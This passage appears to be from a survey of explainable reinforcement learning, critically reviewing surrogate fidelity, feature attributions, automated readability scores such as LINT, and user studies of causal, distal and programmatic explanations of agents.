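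Similar actions do not guarantee similar behaviour either. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network holds a pole almost vertical on a cart, with little movement. A tree distilled from the network chooses forces that rise and fall with the network's on the same recorded states. But each leaf can output only one fixed force. When the tree controls the cart, it switches rapidly between these forces, and the pole keeps rocking.

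*DreamTest* (2026) separates three kinds of fidelity for a learned model that predicts whole episodes: whether it reproduces the agent's actions, whether the predicted states track the real ones, and whether the predicted episode ends at about the right time. The model's predictions accounted for 82% of the variance in the agent's actions in a parking task, 79% for a simulated humanoid and 64% for a small car steered from camera images. These figures come from episodes like those in the training data. The model is meant to rank situations by how likely the agent is to fail in them, so that testers can try the riskiest ones first in the real simulator. A rough imitation may be enough for that, but explaining why the car turned left at a particular moment requires a closer match.

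### Acting alike for different reasons

Suppose a state consists of ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible states, and the agent chooses between two actions. If it visits 200 of these states, its observed behaviour does not determine what it would do in the other 824, so 2⁸²⁴ policies match it in every state it visited. Most of these policies have no short description, but several may be short programs. A search that favours short programs will return one of those, whether or not the network computes anything like it.

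In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) produced networks that match even more closely. They computed an optimal policy for a fully specified environment and trained several networks, each from a different random start, to imitate it on the same data. They then used a model checker, a program that examines all possible behaviour, to find networks that choose the same action in every state they can reach. The importance ranking of the input features differed between some of these networks.

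The rankings came from saliency, which measures how strongly small changes in each input affect the output and can be a poor guide to reasons. A second result does not depend on saliency. When the researchers changed the environment, combinations of the matching networks could do better than individual ones, which would be impossible if the networks still agreed in the new states. Perfect agreement in every state reachable before the change therefore did not determine what the networks would do in states that became reachable afterwards.

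A seemingly direct solution is to measure how the policy itself uses its inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains how each feature influences the policy's probability of choosing an action, rather than how the environment works. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when features become known one at a time, taken over every possible order. Qian and colleagues avoid impossible states by filling in the unknown features from states that the agent visits and that match the known features.

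For the clock agent, that choice hides the shortcut. Suppose the agent builds a depot in a fifth of all steps, and the only features are the clock and the number of depots. When neither is known, the probability of building a depot is 0.2. Learning that it is the tenth minute raises this to 1, and the number of depots then adds nothing. But learning first that there is only one depot also raises it to 1, because in ordinary games that happens only in minutes when the agent builds depots. Whichever feature is learned first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.4, although the agent never uses the number of depots.

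The same difficulty arises outside reinforcement learning. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tests a linear surrogate for a network that predicts house prices, with both trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity held up in the richest tenth of the data but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a language model is the policy and writes out its reasons. Further training raised the share of stated reasons that matched the labelled ones from 38% to 47%, but the paper warns that a match does not show that the stated reason produced the decision.

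### Changing the game and watching the agent

To separate such reasons, researchers can change one of them and see how the agent responds. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this idea to saliency maps (another name for importance maps). They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims included a proposed explanation of what the agent had learned, but the researchers making the claims supported only three of the 46 with further experiments.

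Researchers usually make saliency maps by blurring or masking pixels, which can produce images the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and used the normal image it produced. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the highlighting weakened on one side and strengthened on the other. It therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

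In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers froze, reset or randomised the score, or made it count down, the agent earned less reward, often because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. Moving enemies closer to the agent had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them, which counts against a third claim, that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them.

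These experiments provide stronger evidence against one way of reading the maps than about what the agents do. In the Breakout and enemy tests, the researchers measured changes in the map, not in the agent's actions, so the Breakout agent might still aim at tunnels. Only the Amidar score test measured performance, and it showed that the agent did depend on the score. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then need to test with experiments.

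Causal and programmatic explanations are easier to test in this way because they name the variables. The tester works out what the explanation implies the agent would do after a change, makes the change in the simulator and compares. For the two StarCraft agents, the contrast between one depot and three gives these predictions:

| State of the game | Action the explanation implies | Agent that counts depots | Agent that follows the clock |
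|---|---|---|---|
| 1 depot, minute 10 | Depot | Depot | Depot |
| 3 depots, minute 10 | Barracks | Barracks | Depot |
| 1 depot, minute 11 | Depot | Depot | Barracks |

Ordinary play produces only the situation in the first row, where the agents act alike. Testers have to create the situations in the two rows that distinguish them, just as researchers had to freeze or hide the opponent to expose the shortcut in Pong. Using artificial situations makes the results harder to interpret. A network may respond erratically to a combination it has never seen, whatever it normally relies on. A change can also affect more than the tester intended, which causal researchers call a fat-hand intervention. For example, adding two depots also lets the base support more units, and the agent might be responding to that.

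A program can search for revealing changes automatically. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries the agent's own policy in states near the current one to find the connected region in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes to the state that alter the action. For the clock agent, one such change would be a single minute of game time, and no change in the number of depots alone would appear. The search needs no surrogate, so imitation errors cannot affect the result. However, it requires discrete states made up of separate variables, and whoever chooses the variables still has to include the clock.

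### When the tests disagree

Many researchers test feature rankings by perturbing the features. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the common method is to remove the inputs an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. Removing the other inputs should make little difference.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of ranking features with several versions of this test. One of the seven, the researchers' own TabularSHAP, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and then computes Shapley values for the trees. In CartPole, it did best when they replaced features with zeros. The agreement score between the agent's new and original choices was 0.13 when they masked the features ranked as important, and 0.96 when they masked the unimportant ones.

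Adding small random errors gave the opposite result for the same rankings. Errors in the features ranked as important changed the network's output by 0.45 on average, less than the 0.52 for those ranked as unimportant. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that random disturbances introduce. But masking a feature with zero can give the agent a specific false reading instead of withholding information. In CartPole, for example, an angle of zero means that the pole is exactly upright. A feature can therefore affect what the agent does when the pole appears upright but not what it does when its readings are slightly off, or the reverse.

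### When the program is the policy

When a program replaces the network, the program is the agent, so it describes the agent's behavior exactly, even in states the agent has never visited. If the clock agent were a program, one of its lines would check the game time, and a reader could find the shortcut without an experiment. This is a strong reason to prefer a readable policy over a readable imitation when both perform well enough.

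The text does not show what the agent's choices lead to. To work out whether the agent wins games by following the rule about every fifth minute, a reader still needs a model of the environment, such as the equations of an action influence model. Those equations then no longer have to be used as a substitute for the agent's reasons.

The text also doesn't explain why training produced this rule. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trace a simple agent's choices back to particular experiences. The agent drives in the CARLA simulator and stores its Q values in a table instead of a network. They logged every update to the table, so they can replay the training exactly while leaving some updates out. They focus on "bad experiences", meaning updates in which the car collided, left the road or had a smaller mishap.

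In one state, the agent steered left and braked, which had a value 6.14 points higher than driving straight on. In training episode 435, it had driven straight on in that state and left the road. When the researchers replayed the log without that one update, driving straight on had the higher value, by 1.49 points. When they kept the update but removed its penalty, the agent still braked, as the value of doing so was 0.48 points higher.

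They studied 47 such decisions, each made shortly before a version of the agent trained without the bad experiences, or without their penalties, failed. In 46 cases, they found that removing a small group of experiences, or just their penalties, made the full agent choose the failing version's action. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the decision. In nine test drives, the researchers let a failing version drive up to the decision and then handed control to the full agent. The full agent reached the goal three times, but never when they had removed the relevant experiences from its training.

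The results come from a single training run, and the agent's two best actions were often almost tied, so a small change may have been enough to switch its choice. Ordinary experiences of the alternative action existed for 26 decisions, and removing them also changed 6 of those decisions. The replay shows the effect of editing a fixed log, whereas an agent that had never had an experience would have explored differently afterwards. An exact replay also depends on the table. For a neural network, researchers would have to estimate each experience's influence, and Irfan and colleagues note that such estimates would need their own fidelity checks.

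## Measuring readability without human readers

The case for programmatic policies assumes that people can follow them, but researchers have seldom checked. In 2018, Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and described their racing programs as readable by construction. Their search allowed at most five nested if-statements, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, it kept the one with fewer. They did not test whether this preference for simplicity helped readers.

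Little has changed since. Hu and colleagues leave testing DiPRL with people to future work. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) use programs to decide which job a factory machine should process next. One program chooses among three standard scheduling rules using two conditions, each a weighted sum of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free. They argue that the weights make it easy to analyse which quantities matter, and to demonstrate this, they had ChatGPT-4.1 explain the program.

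Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, suggest that studies with human readers are rare because participants must understand both programming and the task, which makes the studies slow and expensive. The exceptions are small, such as the test in which three people edited LEAPS's programs. Some researchers have therefore looked for measures that a computer can calculate.

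### Following one decision or reading the whole policy

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished two senses of simulatability in 2018. Kohler and colleagues describe one as how hard it is for a person to reproduce the policy's calculation for a given state, and the other as how hard it is to read the entire policy.

The size of a policy can differ a lot from the amount of work needed to follow one of its decisions. In a perfectly balanced decision tree with 127 conditions, following one decision takes 7 checks. In a linear policy, which computes a weighted sum for each action, every decision uses every weight. Lipton argued that a compact neural network can be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep tree.

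Kohler and colleagues measure each sense of readability separately. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate how hard it is to follow one decision, and the size of the policy's code in bytes to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy.

These measures mean little if the policies run on different software. A neural network may use a fast routine for multiplying arrays, while a tree makes one comparison at a time. Kohler and colleagues therefore translate every policy into plain Python that performs each operation in sequence, which they call unfolding. Their example is a linear policy for MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Before unfolding, one line hides the whole calculation:

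```
action = policy.predict(state)
```

After unfolding, with the variables renamed, the policy reads:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054

best = left
action = "push left"
if coast > best:
    best = coast
    action = "coast"
if right > best:
    action = "push right"
```

A reader can now do the calculation by hand. The bottom of the valley is at a position of about −0.5. If the car is standing still there, the scores are 0.09 for left, −0.53 for coasting and 0.44 for right, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left.

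The strategy is simpler than the code. Subtracting the first formula from the third shows that, at the bottom of the valley, the policy pushes left only if the car is already rolling left faster than about 0.009. Otherwise it pushes right, except near top speed, when it coasts. It therefore mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving. Unfolding reveals every operation but does not simplify the result, and neither run time nor size measures whether a reader could simplify it.

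### What the two measures found

Kohler and colleagues compared linear policies, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of tree that tests weighted sums, and four sizes of small neural network. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind almost always got similar scores, even when one had far more parameters than another, but their scores differed after unfolding. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

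No one type of policy gave the best trade-off between reward and readability in every task, so a researcher who wants a readable policy can't assume in advance that a tree will be best. By both measures of readability, the best trade-off came from a neural network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. Only policies that were simple enough by these measures solved Pong, so simplicity and reward did not conflict there. In Seaquest, which has 180 state variables, none of the distilled policies reached the target score.

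The evidence that these measures track human understanding is thin. Kohler and colleagues report that their conclusions resemble those of user studies, in which people found trees easier than models built from equations. But four of the five works they cite on this point, one of them a position paper, have titles about classification models or data mining in medicine rather than agents. A classifier labels each case once, whereas someone overseeing an agent may have to follow its policy over many steps. Kohler and colleagues raise this difference and find that adding up run time over whole episodes leaves the trade-offs unchanged.

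The comparison was also a weak test, because either result on size would have agreed with earlier work. The run-time result agrees with the user studies, and the size result agrees with Lipton's argument about compact networks. If trees had done better on size too, that would have agreed with the user studies. In a further check, the time a computer needed to prove properties of the neural networks rose steeply with both measures, but this doesn't show how hard the networks are for a person to understand.

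Loops are hard to unfold in practice. LEAPS's stair-climbing program repeats two actions until the robot reaches a marker, so the length of its unfolded code would depend on the state. Kohler and colleagues say that unfolding such programs needs further work. Until that work is done, the method does not suit programs that use a short loop to do a long task.

### A short program that is hard to predict from

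Suppose the delivery robot's battery gauge shows 0 to 10 bars, and every address is 1 to 6 kilometres away. One version of its policy has a single condition:

```
if 0.83*battery - 0.47*distance < 1.57:
    charge
else:
    set off
```

Another version is more than twice as long:

```
if distance == 1:
    needed = 3
elif distance <= 3:
    needed = 4
elif distance <= 5:
    needed = 5
else:
    needed = 6

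if battery < needed:
    charge
else:
    set off
```

The two programs always choose the same action for whole numbers of bars and kilometres. Suppose the robot has 3 bars and 2 kilometres to go. With the first program, a reader has to work out that 0.83 × 3 − 0.47 × 2 = 1.55, which is below 1.57, so the robot charges. With the second, the reader sees that 2 kilometres needs 4 bars and the robot has only 3. The second program also shows how many bars a 5-kilometre trip needs, which a reader of the first would have to solve for.

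The first program is smaller in bytes, and the two would take nearly the same time to run. The first needs two multiplications, a subtraction and a comparison, and the second needs an assignment and two to four comparisons. A computer multiplies decimals about as easily as it compares whole numbers, but most people find the multiplication harder. Byte counts also depend on the length of names, so changing "distance" to "d" would shrink both programs without making either clearer.

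Hu and colleagues' CartPole program has the same form as the first version but weights four readings. Suppose the cart is at 0.5 and moving right at 0.2, and the pole leans right by 0.05. If the pole is swinging back to the left at 0.4, the weighted sum is −0.145 and the program pushes right. If the pole is swinging back at 0.5, the sum is 0.085 and the program pushes left. Although the whole policy is one if-statement, a reader would struggle to predict which way it pushes in each case without doing the arithmetic.

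### Describing a program so that it can be rebuilt

Bashir and colleagues replace the human reader with language models. They reason that if a program is readable, someone should be able to describe it in ordinary words well enough for someone else to write it again. Their LINT score (short for "LLM-based interpretability") uses several instances of GPT-4:

1. An explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language, and describes the program in plain English.
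2. A verifier checks the description for programming jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new one.
3. A reconstructor receives the description, but not the program, and writes five programs from it.
4. Ordinary code compares the behaviour of each new program with the original's and keeps the best result.

For a set of n programs, the score is the average similarity:

- LINT = (1/n) × the sum of B(π, π′) over all programs π in the set

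Here π′ is the best reconstruction of π, and B runs from 0 for completely different behaviour to 1 for identical behaviour.

Without the second step, the explainer could just repeat the code. It could even list every weight of a neural network, which would allow a perfect reconstruction of a network nobody understands. The instructions forbid line-by-line descriptions but allow numbers, so the explainer could include the 0.83, 0.47 and 1.57 from the robot's short program. That program might then get a perfect score despite being hard for a person to use.

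Bashir and colleagues tested the score with obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing what it does. They compared ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting numbers and computing factorials, with winning entries from a contest for unreadable C code. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs and none of the obfuscated ones, so the scores were 1.0 and 0.0. This was an easy test, because the contest entries are extreme and the ordinary programs solve textbook problems that GPT-4 very likely knew.

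A finer test used policies for the strategy game MicroRTS, 20 from an automatic search and 10 by human programmers. Bashir and colleagues added either 10 or 23 useless lines to the programs from the search and either 38 or 71 to the human-written ones. The table compares the rebuilt programs with the originals. The first two measures are the share of states in which both programs take the same action and the share of matches against ten opponents in which both get the same result. The third is the difference in units trained or built and resources collected, where lower is better.

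| Programs and measure | No useless lines | Fewer useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Search: same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Search: difference in units and resources | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 |
| Human: same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human: same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Human: difference in units and resources | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

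Every measure got worse as the amount of useless code increased. Programs from the same search tend to behave alike, so a baseline is needed to interpret the scores. A different program picked at random from the search's set chose the same action as the original in 73.3% of states and got the same result in 61.5% of matches. When the amount of useless code was highest, the rebuilt programs were no closer to the originals than a random pick, and their match results agreed less often.

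Useless code is a realistic problem, since LEAPS also produced a program with right turns that cancel out, but it is only one thing that makes a program hard to read. Bashir and colleagues assume that people would find the obfuscated programs harder to read, and they say user studies should remain the gold standard. They also point out that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner hoping to learn from the program, and less about an unusual programming language. They warn against using the score as a training target, because a system could raise the score by getting the explainer to break the rules.

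A high score does not prove that the description captured the program's logic either. One MicroRTS program trains workers in a nested loop, which lets training use the player's resources before any other order can. The rebuilt program trains workers in the main loop, so in principle another order could use the resources first. The two programs still behaved identically, because the player trains workers early in a match, when the other orders that need resources are not yet possible.

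### Language models as stand-ins in prediction tests

A more direct substitute is to give a language model the explanation and ask it to predict what the system will do, as experimenters do with people. Researchers call the language model a simulator, though here it stands in for a reader rather than an environment. Gyevnár and colleagues used Claude 3.5 this way to evaluate AXIS.

There is some evidence that these simulators benefit from explanations as people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studies models that answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without and then with the model's own explanation. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average for a weaker language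 model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations. How useful an explanation seems therefore depends on which simulator the researchers choose.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulator can also score well while hardly using the explanation. The study used text classifiers, including one that predicts people's professions from their biographies. The simulator had to predict the classifier's label even when that label was wrong. The classifier was right on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the text's true label would score 50%.

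With only a description of the task and the names of the labels, the main simulator scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if it matched every correct label, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The simulator had seen no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so the same texts were probably hard for both. Adding explanations changed few of the simulator's predictions, and the average gains were small. Quite different explanations could also score the same. For "dentist", one method gave words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" and counted them against the label. On a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods averaged 0.712. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

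One remedy is to replace the label names with "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, so that the simulator can't rely on what the names mean. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example "surgeon" for Class 0. It contains no information about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every other method of the same type.

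These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for larger models. Poché and colleagues found that explanations helped most clearly when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

They did not test agents, but a simulator could take the same shortcut with agents. In the AXIS test, Claude correctly predicted more than half of the goals and more than half of the next actions without any explanation, about twice the rate of guessing. A simulator could ignore the explanation that the delivery robot charges because it is evening, assume that a sensible robot charges when its battery is low, and be right on every ordinary day. Hiding the names of the actions would not prevent this if the explanation revealed that "action 0" takes the robot to its charger.

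Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the system makes mistakes, and choosing tasks that a simulator cannot solve from prior knowledge. For the robot, that would mean testing evenings when the battery is full, because the explanation and common sense then lead to different predictions. They also recommend comparing several simulators and including an explanation that only leaks the labels, to see how high it scores.

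## Whether explanations help people predict the agent

People, like language models, may predict an agent correctly from common sense without using the explanation. Experimenters can check this by showing the same agent to two groups and giving explanations to only one. Such experiments are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), of which only 16 included a study with users. The two main tests of causal explanations both use StarCraft II, and tests of programs are even rarer.

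### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched the same agent play StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponent. One group saw only the video. Another also received explanations from an older method, which names a relevant variable that the action is likely to increase. A third group received causal explanations from the action influence model, and the last received explanations from a more detailed version of the model, whose graph included the agent's lower-level actions.

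Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action as often as they liked. Each answer appeared as text next to part of the graph. Finally, they watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four, a causal chain from the training clips explained the behaviour, but the numbers were different. Participants did slightly worse on the other four, which required them to combine several chains.

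A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0. The maximum score was 16, and someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8. Madumal and colleagues also rescored the answers with no credit for "I don't know", and the last column shows the resulting share of correct predictions.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions, % |
|---|---|---|
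| Causal explanations | 10.90 | 68 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 63 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56 |
| No explanations | 8.53 | 53 |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. (The paper's text swaps these two values, but its table pairs the smaller one with the larger difference, as expected.) The group with detailed causal explanations did not score significantly differently from any other group, including the one without explanations (p = 0.097).

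People made about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations than with none. The confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to just over 2, so the experiment gives good evidence of a benefit but only a rough idea of its size.

The scores without explanations were low. Only a handful of the 960 answers were "I don't know", so people guessed when they were unsure. It is unclear from the published description whether "I don't know" was one of three options or a fourth. Guessing among the other options would earn 5.3 points on average if there were three of them and 8 if there were two. With two, the group without explanations would have done barely better than chance.

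### Learning the game or learning the agent

Madumal and colleagues conclude that causal explanations helped people understand the agent's strategies better. But the explanations also taught them how the game works, for example that barracks make it possible to train marines. Someone who knows this can work out what a sensible player would do next, and a trained agent often plays sensibly. The action influence model would give the same explanations for an agent that builds supply depots on a fixed schedule, so a higher score does not show that participants had learned this agent's reasons.

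Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' scores and their self-rated experience of StarCraft II. This counts slightly against this reading, because experienced players should have predicted better if knowledge of the game were enough. Madumal and colleagues suggest the correlation was absent because their scenario differs from the standard game. Most participants also had little experience, with an average rating of 2 out of 5, which makes a correlation harder to detect. A better test would give one group the causal graph as a lesson about the game, without mentioning the agent. If that group predicted just as well, the benefit would come from knowing the game.

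The participants' opinions improved less than their predictions. People in the causal group rated their understanding only 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than people without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). They rated the causal explanations significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the explanations based on relevant variables, but only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than for video alone.

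Trust did not rise significantly either, whether people were asked about their confidence in the agent or about how predictable, reliable or safe it was. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact with the agent for longer, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case an explanation that raised trust would have misled people.

### Three scenarios for distal explanations

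*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a second experiment, with 90 people and three scenarios. In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks an enemy. In the rescue scenario, it uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant control separate parts of a map and must complete a series of buildings together.

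Each person went through all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations, which add the later action that the present one makes possible. The researchers varied the combinations so that 30 people saw each kind of explanation in each scenario. Participants then answered four questions about new clips, choosing among three actions and "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

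| Scenario | No explanations | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(One row of the published results gives 50% for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but the accompanying test statistic fits 53%.)

In all three scenarios, people predicted the agent significantly better with distal explanations than with none. Causal explanations helped significantly only in the adversarial scenario, and on only one of two statistical tests (p = 0.019 and p = 0.056). The second experiment therefore gives weaker support for causal explanations than the first.

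Distal explanations had a significant advantage over causal ones only in the collaborative scenario. Participants there answered "What would you do next?", and the score measured whether they chose the action that best supported the agent, not whether they could predict its next action. Distal explanations are well suited to this task because they describe which step is coming. In the two scenarios where participants did predict the agent, distal explanations led by 7 and 9 percentage points, but these differences could be due to chance.

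Guessing among three actions would be right a third of the time. Without explanations, people did little better than that in the adversarial scenario but got 62% right in the rescue scenario. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have had common-sense knowledge of rescue situations.

### Four answers from the same person

The significance of these results depends partly on how one counts the answers. One of the two tests compares proportions, and its published figures fit a calculation with 120 independent answers for each combination, four from each of 30 people. But someone who has understood the agent will tend to get several answers right, and someone who is lost will tend to get several wrong. Four answers from one person therefore hold less information than single answers from four people. A standard correction is:

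- effective number of answers = 120 / (1 + 3 × r)

Here r is the correlation between answers from the same person. If r is 0.2, the 120 answers carry as much information as 75 independent ones. The p-value for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario then rises from 0.019 to about 0.065, which is no longer significant.

In the most extreme case, the correlation r would be 1, and each person's four answers would count as only one. Distal explanations would still be significantly better than both alternatives in the collaborative scenario, but their lead over no explanations in the other two scenarios would no longer be significant. A correlation near 1 is unlikely, however.

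The other test, a t-test, should avoid this problem because it compares each person's total for the scenario. In this test, too, distal explanations were better than none in all three scenarios. However, the p-values match a paired t-test, which is meant for two scores from the same person, while in any one scenario different people saw each kind of explanation. An unpaired test would probably lead to the same conclusion for distal explanations, since most of those differences are large. The choice of test matters more for borderline results, such as the p-value of 0.056 for causal explanations.

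Participants' ratings followed a similar pattern to their scores. In the collaborative scenario, about 40% gave distal explanations the top rating for completeness, sufficient detail, satisfaction and understanding, compared with about 20% for causal explanations. The ratings differed little in the rescue scenario. The paper suggests that people rate an explanation highly when they feel they understand the agent better.

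### Finding out why an agent failed

Someone responsible for an agent may care more about why it just failed than about what it will do next. Singh and colleagues tested whether people could diagnose failures using pictures from a reverse world model, which show a scene in which the agent would have acted as expected.

They randomly assigned 37 people to receive the pictures and 33 to go without. Everyone watched videos of four failed attempts to make coffee and saw four snapshots from each. The recipes used ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on knowing how people normally make coffee. To identify what had changed in the agent's surroundings, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16, or about 6%.

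| Change in the surroundings | Correct without pictures, % | Correct with pictures, % |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 3 | 27 |
| Essential object moved | 33 | 86 |
| Essential object obstructed | 27 | 62 |
| Essential object removed | 42 | 84 |
| All four | 27 | 65 |

The test pooling all four scenarios again treats each person's answers as independent. This barely weakens the conclusion here, because the difference is also significant within each scenario, where each person gave only one answer.

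The missing non-essential object is the best test of whether people understood the agent and not just the task. The recipe did not require this object, so knowing the recipe would not lead anyone to suspect it. One of the 33 people without pictures found the right answer, compared with ten of the 37 with pictures. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect an agent's reliance on something irrelevant, although nearly three-quarters of the people with pictures still missed the right answer.

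The pictures may have worked partly because the agents were unusually brittle. Singh and colleagues trained each one in a single fixed scene so that a small change would make it fail. A picture of what the agent expected would then resemble the original scene, and a participant could find the change by comparing the picture with the changed scene. No group received an ordinary snapshot of the original scene, so the experiment cannot show how much more the reverse world model helps than a snapshot would. An agent trained in varied surroundings would have no single scene to expect, and its pictures might be harder to use.

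People shown pictures were also more satisfied and reported a lower mental workload, although both groups took about three and a half minutes per scenario. They reported more trust too, even though they had watched the agent fail every time. Singh and colleagues count the higher trust as a success. It is useful if it reflects a better idea of when the agent will fail, but the experiment did not test whether people relied on the agent only when they should.

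### Following a tree by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to trace the decisions of three CartPole policies: a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network. A decision list is a tree that checks conditions in order and takes the action attached to the first one that holds.

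Participants found the tree and the list more helpful than the network and were more efficient with them (p < 0.001 for both differences). One would expect this, since even a small network requires a lot of arithmetic. The result confirms that people can simulate a short tree when they have it in front of them, but it does not show that reading the tree would help them anticipate the agent later, as participants in the StarCraft II experiments had to do.

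The method that produced the trees trains soft conditions by gradient descent, then turns each one into a strict test of a single variable. The participants' results therefore apply to the simplified trees, not to the versions that weigh many variables at once.

### Trees, programs and plain text compared

A larger experiment compared different ways of presenting a policy. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They then saw four clips of eight seconds, chose the car's next set of actions from five options each time, and rated their confidence. Afterwards, they repeated the predictions with one of four explanations:

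- a diagram of the decision tree that controlled the car
- the same logic as a program of if-else statements
- a description of the tree in ordinary prose
- a simplified version of that description, with indentation

The researchers scored the change in each person's predictions as:

- score = (sum of c × d with the explanation) − (sum of c × d without it)

Here c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and d is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone answers a question wrongly with confidence 0.6, then correctly with confidence 0.8 after reading the explanation. That question adds 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 to the score. Over four questions, the score can range from −8 to 8.

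Trees raised the score that includes confidence by 2.5 points compared with the simplified text, and programs raised it by 1.4. People with trees also got about 1.3 more answers right out of four than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with ordinary prose. The evidence for programs is weaker, since the researchers report a significant advantage only on the score that includes confidence, and only over the simplified text.

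By contrast, participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program harder to use than any other format. One person called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Another complained that it had made them doubt their first answer, though this is not necessarily a fault if that answer was wrong.

Experience with computing made a large difference. People with little experience predicted better from the simplified text than from the tree or the program, while those with more experience did better with the tree or the program. The tree and the program contained the same rules, so the difference in their ratings came from presentation. This is a practical problem for programmatic policies, because code that a researcher finds readable may discourage the person who has to oversee the agent.

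The car also differed from most agents that need explaining. Its policy was a tree that an online worker had filled in by hand, with at most fifteen boxes on four levels, so the explanations were short and exact. A distilled tree with hundreds of nodes, or a surrogate whose outputs sometimes differ from its network's, would be harder to use. Everyone received an explanation on the second attempt, so practice may account for some of the improvement over the first, but it would not favour one format over another.

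### How little evidence there is for programs

The highway-car experiment appears to be one of very few in which people used a program to predict an agent's behavior. The paper reporting it cites a related 2019 study by Booth and colleagues, which compared policies written in different logical forms. In the studies of LEAPS and INTERPRETER, people edited programs or rated how easy they would be to adjust, but did not predict what the agent would do next.

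The evidence that programmatic policies help people predict agents therefore comes mostly from one short program, which helped on one measure and which people disliked using. Programs may still help, because a person with enough time and training can run a short one step by step and get the right answer every time, which no causal explanation allows. But nobody seems to have measured how often people do this correctly with the racing programs, the Atari trees or the code that language models write.

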